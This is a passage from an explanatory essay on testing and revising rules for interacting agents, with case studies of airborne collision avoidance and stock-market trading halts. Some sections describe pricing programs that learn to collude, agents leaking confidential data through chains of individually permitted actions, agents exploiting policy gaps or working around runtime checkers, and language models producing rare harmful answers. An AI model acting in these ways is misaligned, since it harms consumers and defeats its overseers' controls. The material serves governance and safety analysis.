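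The *Lucas critique*, which the American economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, is that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people's behaviour depends partly on the policy in force. For example, an authority might consider letting petrol stations change their prices only once a day. It has records of how stations reacted to one another when they could change prices at any time, but the stations' software would learn new reactions under the new rule. The rule could even backfire. Calvano and colleagues cite theory and laboratory experiments suggesting that firms coordinate more easily when they have to hold a price for a while.

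Agents also adapt to one another, which complicates testing. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated market. But when they paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose again in less than a tenth of the original learning time. A short test against an unfamiliar rival could therefore make a colluding program look harmless.

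These problems are smaller when agents cannot learn. A fixed program behaves the same way until its owner replaces it, so old data about it stay useful longer.

### Rules about sequences of actions

A designer can write rules about how actions combine without listing every combination. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that rules for language-model agents must judge whole sequences of actions. Reading a database and sending an email are each harmless, but reading the database and then sending an email may leak confidential data. An ordinary access permission covers one type of action at a time, so an agent with both permissions can leak the data without exceeding either.

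The conditional prohibition described earlier can handle this example. Reading confidential data is the condition, sending an email outside the company is the forbidden state, and a human's approval could serve as the deadline.

A problem that arises between two agents is harder to detect. In a bank, an information barrier separates advisers, who know about pending deals, from traders. An advisory agent reads data about a deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent, whose reply may contain related information. Neither agent has broken a rule on its own, and neither agent's trace is enough to detect the problem, so the bank needs a record that covers both.

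Kaptein and colleagues write each rule as a function π(A, P, s*, Σ) that gives the probability that an action breaks the rule. A is the agent's identity, P the steps it has taken so far, s* the action it proposes and Σ a shared record of relevant facts about all the agents. An access permission uses only A and the type of action, while the information barrier needs Σ as well. A checking program evaluates all the rules before the action runs and combines their scores:

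v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

With ten rules that each give a score of 0.1, v is about 0.65. The checker could therefore block an action that no single rule would have stopped, which is overreach if the action was useful. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running new rules without enforcement to see what they would have blocked.

Their paper contains no experiments, and two of its three authors work at a company that is developing such a checker. The framework also assumes that agents don't plan ways around it, and the paper warns that a constraint can lead agents to take paths nobody anticipated. Somebody still has to know which sequences are dangerous. The checker also covers only one organisation's agents, and two rival petrol companies would not normally share a Σ. Even if they did, a price cut followed by a rival's price cut could be collusion or ordinary competition.

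### Would clear responsibility be enough?

One could still argue that good rules for single agents are enough if a named person or company is responsible for each agent. Owners who must pay for harm have a reason to look for dangerous interactions themselves, so no authority has to examine a million joint behaviours. The law can also deal with harm that has several causes. Under *joint and several liability*, for example, a victim can recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties.

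This can work well when one organisation controls all the agents and bears the losses, because it can change any agent that causes trouble. Reid and colleagues call this arrangement singular governance and contrast it with federated governance, where several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, and with open environments, where no central authority exists. They warn that interactions between agents across organisational boundaries can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

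Responsibility also requires some standard of wrongdoing. Hammond and colleagues note that liability often depends on a failure to take reasonable care. If neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it, nobody may be liable.

The German petrol stations show how this could happen. Margins in two-station markets rose only when both stations adopted the software, so each owner could truthfully say that their own adoption would not have raised margins without the other's. Making the programs more obedient would not help either, because the owners want higher profits.

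A stricter law could make owners pay even if they had taken reasonable care. But a court would need to know which stations used the software, and Assad and colleagues had to infer this from price data. Laws that require companies to report incidents might supply some of the missing records, but only if someone recognised the higher margins as an incident. The stricter law would also have to treat the joint rise in margins as a harm that owners must pay for. That would be a rule about the whole system, and the objection was that good rules for single agents make such rules unnecessary.

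## When testing and revision improve a policy

If a first policy will almost certainly miss some cases, the obvious remedy is to try it out, see what goes wrong and change the rules. This works only under certain conditions:

- Somebody notices the failures.
- They can trace each failure to a rule and not just to an agent that disobeyed it.
- Everyone affected can survive the failure.
- The repair doesn't create a worse problem than the one it solves.
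- The agents will face roughly the same situations in use as they did in the tests.

Failures can easily go unnoticed. Drivers who paid more at German petrol stations had little way to tell that pricing software was responsible. Doctors have a similar problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that anyone who reads that a treatment caused no serious harm ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm.

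### What a thousand test runs find

Suppose a policy can fail in several different ways, or *kinds* of failure. A *run* is one episode in which agents act under the policy, such as a negotiation or an hour of traffic, and kind i occurs in any run with probability pᵢ. The chance that n runs all miss kind i is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The chance that they all miss it and the next run then shows it is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected probability that the next run shows a kind nobody has seen:

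expected unseen probability = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, call the unseen probability the *missing mass*. The formula assumes that runs are independent, probabilities stay the same, and each run shows at most one kind of failure. If designers also perfectly repair every kind they see, the formula gives the remaining failure rate.

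Suppose a policy has 10 common kinds of failure, each occurring in 1% of runs, and 1,000 rare kinds, each occurring in 0.001% of runs. At first, 11% of runs fail.

| Test runs | Failures from common kinds | Failures from rare kinds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.0004% | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 10,000 | almost none | 0.90% | 0.90% |
| 100,000 | almost none | 0.37% | 0.37% |

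After 1,000 runs, the testers have almost certainly found all ten common kinds of failure, but only about ten of the thousand rare kinds. Fixing these removes about 91% of failures. Fixing the kinds found in the next 9,000 runs removes less than 10% of the remaining failures.

Real software also shows diminishing returns from testing. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) analysed the test records of a command-and-control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the expected time to the next failure rose nearly fourfold, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

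The example optimistically assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only one in ten, each common kind of failure has a 37% chance of going undetected in 1,000 runs, and the remaining failure rate is 4.7% instead of 1%.

It also assumes perfect repairs. Repairing one of the rare kinds of failure lowers the failure rate by only 0.001 percentage points. If the repair has a 1-in-1,000 chance of introducing a new failure that occurs in 1% of runs, it adds as much failure on average as it removes. Littlewood and Strigini report evidence that some large programs eventually reach a point where a fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Revised rules have caused new failures too, as the next section describes.

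### Estimating what the tests missed

In practice, nobody knows the probabilities pᵢ or how many kinds of failure exist. The *Good–Turing estimate* needs only the test results. According to *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes. The estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 12 kinds of failure each appeared exactly once in 1,000 runs, the chance that the next run shows a new kind is about 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

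The estimate works because the kinds seen once are mostly rare, so their number indicates how many other rare kinds the tests have missed. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once in n runs is Σ npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives the formula for the missing mass, except with exponent n − 1 instead of n. In the example above, about 9.9 kinds would appear exactly once in 1,000 runs, so the estimate would average 0.99%, the correct answer.

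The count is valid only if the policy stays the same while the tests run. If a designer repairs each failure as soon as it appears, no kind of failure can appear twice. All of the roughly 20 kinds found would then count as seen once, and the estimate would be 2%, about double the true value.

The count also requires a record of every occurrence. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, warn against using public lists of software defects, because people usually file a defect once, however many users have encountered it. Testers must also agree on which failures are of the same kind. If they put every crash into one category, they will soon have seen that category twice, and the estimate will be zero.

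The estimate is a cautious upper limit, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe it, only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects, the estimate after 50 encounters averaged 8.1%, compared with a true value of 7.7%. However, it was at least as high as the true value in only 57% of samples.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a mathematical guarantee that limits the estimate's error. With 1,000 runs, the limit is about 16 percentage points in either direction, at 95% confidence. The guarantee covers every possible mix of failures, and typical errors are much smaller; in the worked example, the typical error would be about 0.3 points. But testers can make the error worse by recalculating the estimate every day and stopping on the first day it looks low enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026)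 develops a different estimate that stays valid when testers use the results to decide when to stop.

### When the tests find no failures

If no run fails, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, even though failures may still be possible. The *rule of three* is more useful in this case. After n runs without a failure, it puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The rule comes from the chance of seeing no failures in n runs, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true failure rate is p. For 1,000 runs, this chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure.

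In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed that their operations had no complications. Drug regulators use it too. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that companies apply it to side effects that did not occur in any trial, although this can make some side effects look more common than they are.

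At a million interactions a day, a failure rate of 0.3% means 3,000 failures. A policy could therefore pass 1,000 tests and still fail thousands of times on its first day. Testers would need about three million runs without a failure to show, at the same confidence, that the policy fails no more than once a day.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies similar reasoning to aircraft. Suppose a control system is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that limit, it would fail about once in ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

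Repairing the software during testing doesn't help enough. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, one program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. If repairs kept reducing the chance at that pace, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aircraft standard, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running. The exact figure is unreliable because it extends a trend far beyond six data points, but the estimates for the other five programs were similar, ranging from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

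These limits apply to what testing can prove, so a system might be extremely reliable even if no one can show it in advance. Many policies also have much easier reliability targets. If a bad order from a trading program costs a few pounds, its owner might accept one such order in 10,000, and 30,000 runs without a failure would be enough evidence.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A serious objection to trial and error is that some errors are too harmful to make even once. If agents that control a power grid cause a blackout that kills people, improving the rules afterward will not undo the deaths. Suppose such a failure has a one-in-a-million chance per run. A test of 1,000 runs will almost certainly miss it, but at a million runs a day, the chance of at least one failure on the first day is 63%.

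One reply is *staged deployment*, in which the operator tries the policy on a few agents or in a small area and expands only if the results are good. An early failure then harms fewer people, and the evidence comes from real use. Some reliance on real use is hard to avoid. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, thought that nobody could soundly demonstrate very high reliability before the software was in operation.

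The rule of three shows why the stages should grow slowly. After n runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n. If the next stage has ten times as many runs, the operator should be prepared for about 30 failures, compared with about three if it has the same number of runs. Littlewood and Strigini similarly show, by a different method, that an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for some time without failing should give it only an even chance of lasting that long again.

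Staged deployment works best when the damage grows with the number of failures. It is not enough when a single failure is unacceptable, because that failure could happen in the first stage. It can also miss failures that appear only when many agents follow the same policy. For example, a trial of pricing software at only one of two competing petrol stations would have shown no rise in margins.

Operators can also learn from *near misses*, where harm almost occurred. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this for language models. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply if someone repeats it thousands of times. The researchers estimated each request's probability of producing a harmful answer, then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest one in a much larger set of requests. They tested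 this on Claude models from 2024, using sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to make predictions about sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

This is useful evidence about failures that have not happened yet, but a factor of ten is a large error when the harm is irreversible. The method also requires the developer to know which harm to look for, and it assumes that the test requests resemble those in real use and that attackers don't adapt.

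The objection is therefore right about harms that are unacceptable even once, and the designer has to prevent them in some other way. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear industry guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants that needed a lower risk had to have separate safety mechanisms. Similarly, the checking program in Ghoroghi's office building can stop a command that nobody foresaw, but somebody had to recognise overheating as a danger first.

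It is risky to assume that two safeguards fail independently. If they did, two safeguards that each fail once in 10,000 times would both fail only once in 100 million. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. An agent and a checker that use the same language model could well share mistakes too.

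### When agents adapt

All these calculations assume that each kind of failure keeps the same probability. Agents that learn can change that probability, because an agent that profits from a gap will probably use it again. In the example with 1,000 rare kinds of failure, each kind occurs about ten times a day if there are a million runs a day. If one of those occurrences earns an agent money, that kind of failure could become common within days. If other agents copy the behavior, the runs are no longer independent either.

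Software testing provides some evidence of how much this matters. A *fuzzer* tests software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. Some fuzzers learn by keeping inputs that reached new parts of the software and trying variations on them. In 2018, Böhme found that the Good–Turing estimate worked reasonably well even for a fuzzer of this type. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) concluded that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk when a fuzzer learns, because its chance of finding a given error rises over time. A tester who relied on them might stop when the test should have run orders of magnitude longer. An agent that searches for profitable gaps in a policy does something similar, so the same estimates would probably be too low for it as well.

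Adaptation also makes early tests a poor guide to later behaviour. The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied learned slowly, so an authority that watched only the first 1,000 periods might have seen no collusion and concluded, by the rule of three, that it occurs in at most 0.3% of periods. Butler and Finelli note that if the chance of failure changes over time, testers must estimate it separately for each point in time, which requires even more testing.

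Repairs also become less reliable. In the formula, removing one kind of failure doesn't affect the others. But an agent that can no longer exploit one gap in the policy has a reason to look for another, so a repair can make other failures more likely. The failure rate may then barely fall, even though every repair fixed the failure it targeted.

Learning can make a rare failure easier for testers to find. A kind of failure with a 0.001% probability per run has only a 1% chance of appearing in 1,000 runs. If agents learn to exploit it in 1% of their runs, it will almost certainly appear in another 1,000 runs. Testers can therefore let the agents learn under the policy before counting failures, and do so again after each revision.

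## Revising rules after failures in use: aircraft and stock markets

People discover some missed cases only after a policy is in use. Aircraft collision avoidance and stock-market trading halts are good examples, because investigators and regulators have published what failed, what they changed and what happened next. Most of the changes helped, but several caused new failures, and one took almost sixteen years to reach all the aircraft that needed it.

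### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

Regulators worldwide require large passenger and cargo aircraft to carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain how it works. Each unit exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft to find their distance and altitude, and then follows these steps:

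1. It extends both flight paths in straight lines to estimate when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be.
2. If both numbers are small, it simulates a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds.
3. It picks the direction that gives more separation, and the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough.
4. It announces the manoeuvre to the pilot, for example "Climb, climb", and sends the other aircraft a message not to climb.

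The announcement is called a *resolution advisory*. If both units pick the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher identification number has to switch. This solves the problem of the two drivers on a narrow road, who crashed because they could not signal to each other.

The solution depends on pilots following the units' advice. Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, report that most pilots in the airspace around Boston did not respond promptly and correctly, and that a relatively high percentage moved in the wrong direction. Some may have been following a controller's instructions, while others may have seen the other aircraft and trusted their own judgement. Version 7.0 of TCAS II, which Europe has required since 2000, therefore allowed a *reversal*. If one pilot descended after an advisory to climb, the units could swap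 their advice so that the other aircraft climbed instead. The previous version could reverse an advisory only when the other aircraft had no TCAS.

### A reversal that never came

Version 7.0 often failed to reverse its advisories when it should have. *SIR Final Report* (Chabert, 2004) traces the problem to three rules. Suppose aircraft A is advised to climb and aircraft B to descend, but A's pilot descends.

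The first rule allowed B to switch to a climb only if B was at least 100 feet above A, which never happens if both aircraft descend at the same rate from the same altitude. The second rule allowed only the aircraft with the lower identification number to start a reversal. The third made each unit predict its own aircraft's path as if the pilot were following the advisory. The unit on A therefore predicted a climb that was not happening and did not change its advisory.

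Analysts working for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, found the flaw by simulation in early 2000 and proposed a change the same year. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided near Yaizu, Japan, and about 100 people were hurt when one of them manoeuvred violently. In July 2001, two aircraft over Belgium passed each other 108 feet apart vertically. In Chabert's simulation of that encounter, a reversal came one second before the aircraft were closest, too late to help.

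On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 were both flying at 36,000 feet on converging paths near Überlingen in Germany:

- *21:34:49:* A controller told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly.
- *21:34:56:* TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev crew followed the controller, and the Boeing crew followed TCAS.
- *21:35:03:* The controller repeated the instruction to descend.
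- *21:35:10:* TCAS advised the Boeing to descend faster.
- *21:35:24:* TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb faster.
- *21:35:32:* The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

This was a gap in the rules even though the Tupolev crew did not follow the advisory, because reversals were meant to protect aircraft when a pilot didn't comply. The Boeing crew did everything TCAS advised. Chabert concludes that TCAS worked as specified but the reversal rules failed to achieve their purpose. It was also a conflict, because the Tupolev crew had two incompatible instructions. The training material in EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) settles the conflict with an order of priority, under which pilots should follow the advisory even if it contradicts the controller.

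### Repairing the reversal rules

The change that analysts proposed in 2000 had two weaknesses. It could help in only about half of the relevant encounters, because the aircraft with the higher identification number still couldn't start a reversal. In a model of American airspace, it also made one type of encounter more dangerous.

The engineers kept the rule about identification numbers because the new units had to work with older versions of TCAS that would still be in use. To work around the rule, their improved proposal of 2004 has each unit check repeatedly whether the two aircraft are heading for nearly the same altitude, whichever pilot is at fault. If its own pilot is moving against the advisory, the unit predicts the aircraft's path from its actual movement. The proposal also relaxes the 100-foot rule.

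The proposal also fixed a problem that version 7.0 had introduced. In one simulated encounter, both crews followed every advisory, but a late reversal brought the aircraft within 100 feet of each other. Without the reversal, they would have passed more than 400 feet apart. The new rules block a reversal if it would come too late and the crew has not had time to act on the first advisory.

Engineers measure such changes with a *risk ratio*:

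risk ratio = P(near collision with TCAS) / P(near collision without TCAS)

A near collision here means that two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. A ratio of 20% means that there are a fifth as many near collisions with TCAS as without it, counting any that TCAS causes. In Chabert's simulations of European airspace, with one crew ignoring TCAS's advisories, the change lowered the ratio from 19.0% to 16.8%. The improvement is modest because most of those encounters did not involve the flaw. Zeitlin and colleagues report simulations of encounters that did, in which the ratio fell from 15.9% to 7.2%.

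Chabert found no near collisions caused by the change, but later simulations at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory found some. According to Zeitlin and colleagues, the old rules would be slightly safer if more than about 99% of pilots followed their advisories. But at realistic rates of compliance, keeping the old rules was about seven times as risky as changing them. Engineers who read the proposed code line by line also found a few significant logical errors, which they could correct before the change became a standard.

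### An instruction that pilots misread

Version 7.1 also fixed an ambiguous announcement. An aircraft climbing towards another can often avoid it by climbing more slowly. In such cases, the version before 7.0 announced "Reduce climb, reduce climb". Chabert and Drévillon (2008), in *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1*, explain that some pilots heard only "climb" and climbed faster. Version 7.0 replaced the announcement with "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", but this doesn't specify which way to adjust it.

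In 2003, an Airbus A320 over France was climbing towards another A320 at about 3,300 feet per minute when TCAS advised its crew to reduce the climb rate to 1,000. They increased it to more than 6,000 instead, and the aircraft came within 300 feet vertically and 0.8 nautical miles horizontally of each other. Several European airlines found in their flight data that crews responded in the wrong direction to almost 5% of these advisories. Better training reduced these errors, but not enough to solve the problem.

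The announcement could cause trouble even when pilots understood it. EUROCONTROL gives the example of a pilot who slows the climb to 500 feet per minute, as advised, but still climbs past the altitude the controller had assigned, which sets off an advisory in the aircraft above. Version 7.1 replaced the announcement with "Level off, level off", which tells pilots exactly what to do.

### From a standard to every cockpit

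Standards bodies in the United States and Europe completed version 7.1 in 2008. Chabert and Drévillon estimated that the two flaws in version 7.0 would together cause one collision over Europe every three years, and that full adoption of version 7.1 would reduce this to one every twelve years.

These estimates are very uncertain because the frequency of failed reversals is based on just two events at one airline over fourteen months. Zeitlin and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.57 to 17 events per million flight hours. If their other assumptions are right, this flaw alone could have caused between one collision a year and one every thirty years.

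Chabert and Drévillon also compared timetables for the upgrade. The model predicted the next collision in 2017 if airlines upgraded steadily from 2009 to the end of 2011, but in 2012 if they waited until shortly before a deadline at the end of 2013. Requiring version 7.1 only on new aircraft would do little good, because existing ones stay in service for so long.

The slowest timetable they considered ran from January 2011 to December 2013, and they described both dates as late. European law did not require version 7.1 on new aircraft until March 2012, or on existing aircraft until December 2015.

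No two airliners collided over Europe from 2009 to 2015. If collisions happened once every three years on average, there would be about a 10% chance of seven years without one. The estimate was probably too high, though luck and early upgrades may also explain the absence of collisions.

### Computing the rules instead of writing them

Engineers wrote the TCAS rules by hand and added exceptions as problems appeared. Lincoln Laboratory and other organisations then developed a replacement, ACAS X. Its designers describe how aircraft and pilots behave, and a computer works out the rules.

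The description has two parts. One gives the probability of each possible next situation, given the current one and the advisory. It includes many possible delays before a pilot responds, whereas TCAS assumes a fixed one. The other assigns costs: a very large one to a near collision, and small ones to an advisory, a reversal or a steeper manoeuvre. The computer then uses *dynamic programming*, which starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards. For every situation s at time t, it calculates

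V(s, t) = the minimum over a of [cost(a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′, t + 1)]

Here a is a possible advisory (or no advisory), and V(s′, t + 1) is the expected cost of the next situation, which the computer has already calculated. The best advisory is the one with the lowest total.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an advisory a penalty of 1. If the chance of a near collision is 0.05% without an advisory and 0.01% with one, the expected penalties are 5 and 2, so the unit should issue the advisory. If the chance without an advisory is only 0.005%, the expected penalty is 0.5, which is less than the penalty for an advisory, so the unit should not issue one. The real problem can have as many as 10 million situations, but in 2012 an ordinary desktop computer could solve it in about ten minutes. The solution is stored as a table, and the unit on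 the aircraft looks up the best advisory in it every second.

The table contained a rule that surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. If two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, it can be best to wait briefly and see which one ends up higher. TCAS did not wait, so it sometimes chose a direction that it later had to reverse.

In simulations, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that ACAS X reduced collision risk by 47% and the number of advisories by 40% compared with TCAS. The reduction in advisories matters because, in some situations, more than 80% of TCAS advisories occur during normal, safe procedures, and some operators switch the advisories off when landing on parallel runways.

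But ACAS X did worse than TCAS on parallel runways, issuing 10,363 advisories for aircraft approaching them, compared with 7,580 for TCAS. The designers had not included these approaches in the model, so the computed rules did not treat two aircraft flying side by side as normal. Computing the rules therefore doesn't eliminate missed cases, because a designer can leave a situation out of the model as easily as out of a list of rules. Engineers have to search for these omissions too, for example with adaptive stress testing, which the next section covers.

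These results come from an early version of ACAS X, which changed further before standards bodies published a standard for large aircraft in 2018. ACAS X might also make future revisions faster, because manufacturers can load a new table without rewriting the software, although regulators would still have to approve the new table.

### Trading halts that prices outgrew

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by almost 23%. The next day, heavy selling overwhelmed the markets, and exchanges suspended trading in different shares and contracts at different times. In October 1988, the exchanges adopted a planned alternative, the *circuit breaker*. All stock and related markets would halt for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day, and for two hours if it fell 400 points.

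These triggers originally represented falls of 12% and 19%. A government working group had proposed reviewing them every quarter to keep the percentages about the same, but the triggers stayed at 250 and 400 points for more than eight years while share prices rose. Levitt (1998), who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told the Senate in *Testimony of Arthur Levitt* that by January 1997 a 250-point fall was only 3.7%. The SEC, which regulates American stock markets, had been asking the exchanges to raise the triggers since 1995. The exchanges raised them to 350 and 550 points in early 1997.

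On 14 October 1997, Phillips (1997), in *Circuit Breakers*, questioned whether circuit breakers deserved their reputation as a success, since the markets had never had to restart after a halt. The first halt came on 27 October, when the Dow reached the first trigger at 2:36 p.m. and trading stopped for 30 minutes. At 3:30, the Dow reached the second trigger, which closed the markets half an hour early. The Dow rose 4.7% the next day.

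The first halt was an overreach. The SEC staff report *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) found that trading had been orderly and that the Dow had fallen only 4.5%, as it had on 11 earlier days since 1945. Every firm the staff interviewed thought the trigger was too low.

The prospect of the second halt may have sped up the fall. Traders who expect a market to close may hurry to sell while they can, which pushes prices towards the trigger. Economists call this a *magnet effect*. Large American companies' shares fell by 0.03% a minute in the hour and a half before the first halt and by 0.10% a minute between the two halts. Almost all the firms said that the second trigger had a strong magnet effect. Some selling also seems to have moved to futures, which traders could sell faster.

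The staff were less certain, because the fall did not steadily speed up as the Dow approached the trigger. The evidence was weaker still for the first trigger, because the Dow had come within seven points of it at 1:59 p.m. and then recovered about 70. Firms that traded with quantitative models also said that their models took no account of halts and that they couldn't add them that afternoon. Those models could not have contributed to a magnet effect in 1997, but the firms could easily change them before the next halt.

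In April 1998, the exchanges changed the triggers from fixed numbers of points to falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow, which they converted into points every quarter. According to Levitt, triggers of 10% and 20% would have halted trading in only two episodes since 1915, the crashes of 1929 and 1987. The new rules also let trading continue if the Dow fell by 10% after 2:30 p.m., so that the market could close normally.

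### The Flash Crash and limits on single stocks

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Dow was down about 9% at its lowest point, at about 2:47 p.m. This *Flash Crash* did not trigger a market-wide halt, and even a 10% fall would not have, because it was after 2:30 p.m.

In a joint report that September, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, described an automated program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts for an investment fund. The program's rule was to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. As other programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them to one another, trading volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster. The exchange where the futures traded disputed how much this program mattered. The exchange's own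 safeguard paused trading for five seconds, which does seem to have helped, as prices began to recover soon afterwards.

Because the market-wide rule depended on an index, it also offered no protection when a single stock collapsed. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, with some shares selling for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

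In June 2010, the exchanges began to pause trading for five minutes in any large company's stock that moved 10% within five minutes. But a single mistaken trade could set off a pause. Since April 2013, a new rule, *limit up-limit down*, has prevented such trades by allowing trading only within a band around the average price of the last five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If trading cannot return to the band within 15 seconds, it stops for five minutes. The exchanges also lowered the market-wide triggers to falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500, a broader index. The first two halt trading for 15 minutes, and the third closes the market for the day.

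The first serious test came on 24 August 2015 (Novick, De Jesus et al., *US Equity Market Structure*, 2015). Prices fell sharply before the market opened, with the most heavily traded fund already down more than 5% (SEC, *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015*, 2015). The fall did not reach the market-wide trigger of 7%, but the limits on single stocks and funds caused 1,278 halts, more than 80% of them in exchange-traded products.

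Most of these products are funds that hold many shares and trade like a single stock. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying the fund when it is too cheap. That morning, they often couldn't tell what the shares were worth. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that other safeguards had delayed the opening of nearly half of the New York Stock Exchange shares that funds held. The funds' prices plunged, which set off the halts. Two rules that both protected investors from sudden falls therefore worked badly together.

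The delayed openings do not fully explain the halts, since a fund that tracks companies on Nasdaq, a different exchange, was also extremely volatile. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the halts to a surge in trading just as fewer traders were willing to take the other side.

People in the industry agreed that the limits needed to change, but InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* reports that they disagreed about how. In 2016, the exchanges fixed one weakness. If a stock or fund had no opening trade, they would base its first price band on the previous day's closing price instead of on quotes that might be far from its value.

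In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the S&P 500 fell 7% on each of four days (the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th), triggering a 15-minute trading halt each time. The index never fell far enough to reach the second trigger. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. This conclusion is encouraging, but the group included the exchanges that run the halts, and nobody can observe how prices would have moved without them.

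### Halts that hasten selling

China introduced its own market-wide halts on 1 January 2016. If an index of 300 large companies fell 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it fell 7%, the market closed for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell far enough to trigger both halts. It did so again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than 15 minutes in total. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and said it had done more harm than good, partly because of a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt.

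| Market-wide rule | First trigger | Second trigger |
|---|---|---|
| US, October 1988 | 250 points (12%) | 400 points (19%) |
| US, July 1996 | 250 points (4.5%) | 400 points (7%) |
| US, 27 October 1997 | 350 points (4.5%) | 550 points (7.1%) |
| US, from April 1998 | 10% | 20% |
| US, from April 2013 | 7% | 13% |
| China, January 2016 | 5% | 7% |

China's triggers were almost the same as the ones the United States had abandoned in 1998. In both cases, the second trigger was less than three percentage points beyond the first and closed the market for the day. After the first halt, traders had good reason to fear they would soon be unable to sell. In March 2020, by contrast, prices had to fall another six percentage points to reach the second trigger, which would have stopped trading for only 15 minutes.

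Economists had predicted a magnet effect long before. In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed that traders who fear a halt may trade earlier, which makes the halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model, in which prices become much more volatile as they approach the trigger. In that model, a halt can still leave investors better off overall if much of the trading is irrational speculation.

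Evidence from real markets is less clear. A 2003 study of Taiwan, where each stock had a daily price limit, found that prices sped up as they approached the upper limit but found only weak evidence of this near the lower one. China's experience is hard to interpret because share prices were already falling for other reasons and kept falling after the regulator suspended the rule. The magnet effect is therefore probably real, but its size seems to depend on where the triggers are and what happens when prices reach them.

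### Slow repairs and new failures

| Flaw | Known by | Repaired | Delay | Side effect of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS fails to reverse | Early 2000 | December 2015 (Europe) | Almost 16 years | Slightly more risk if nearly all pilots comply |
| Pilots misread "Adjust vertical speed" | October 2003 | December 2015 (Europe) | 12 years | None clear |
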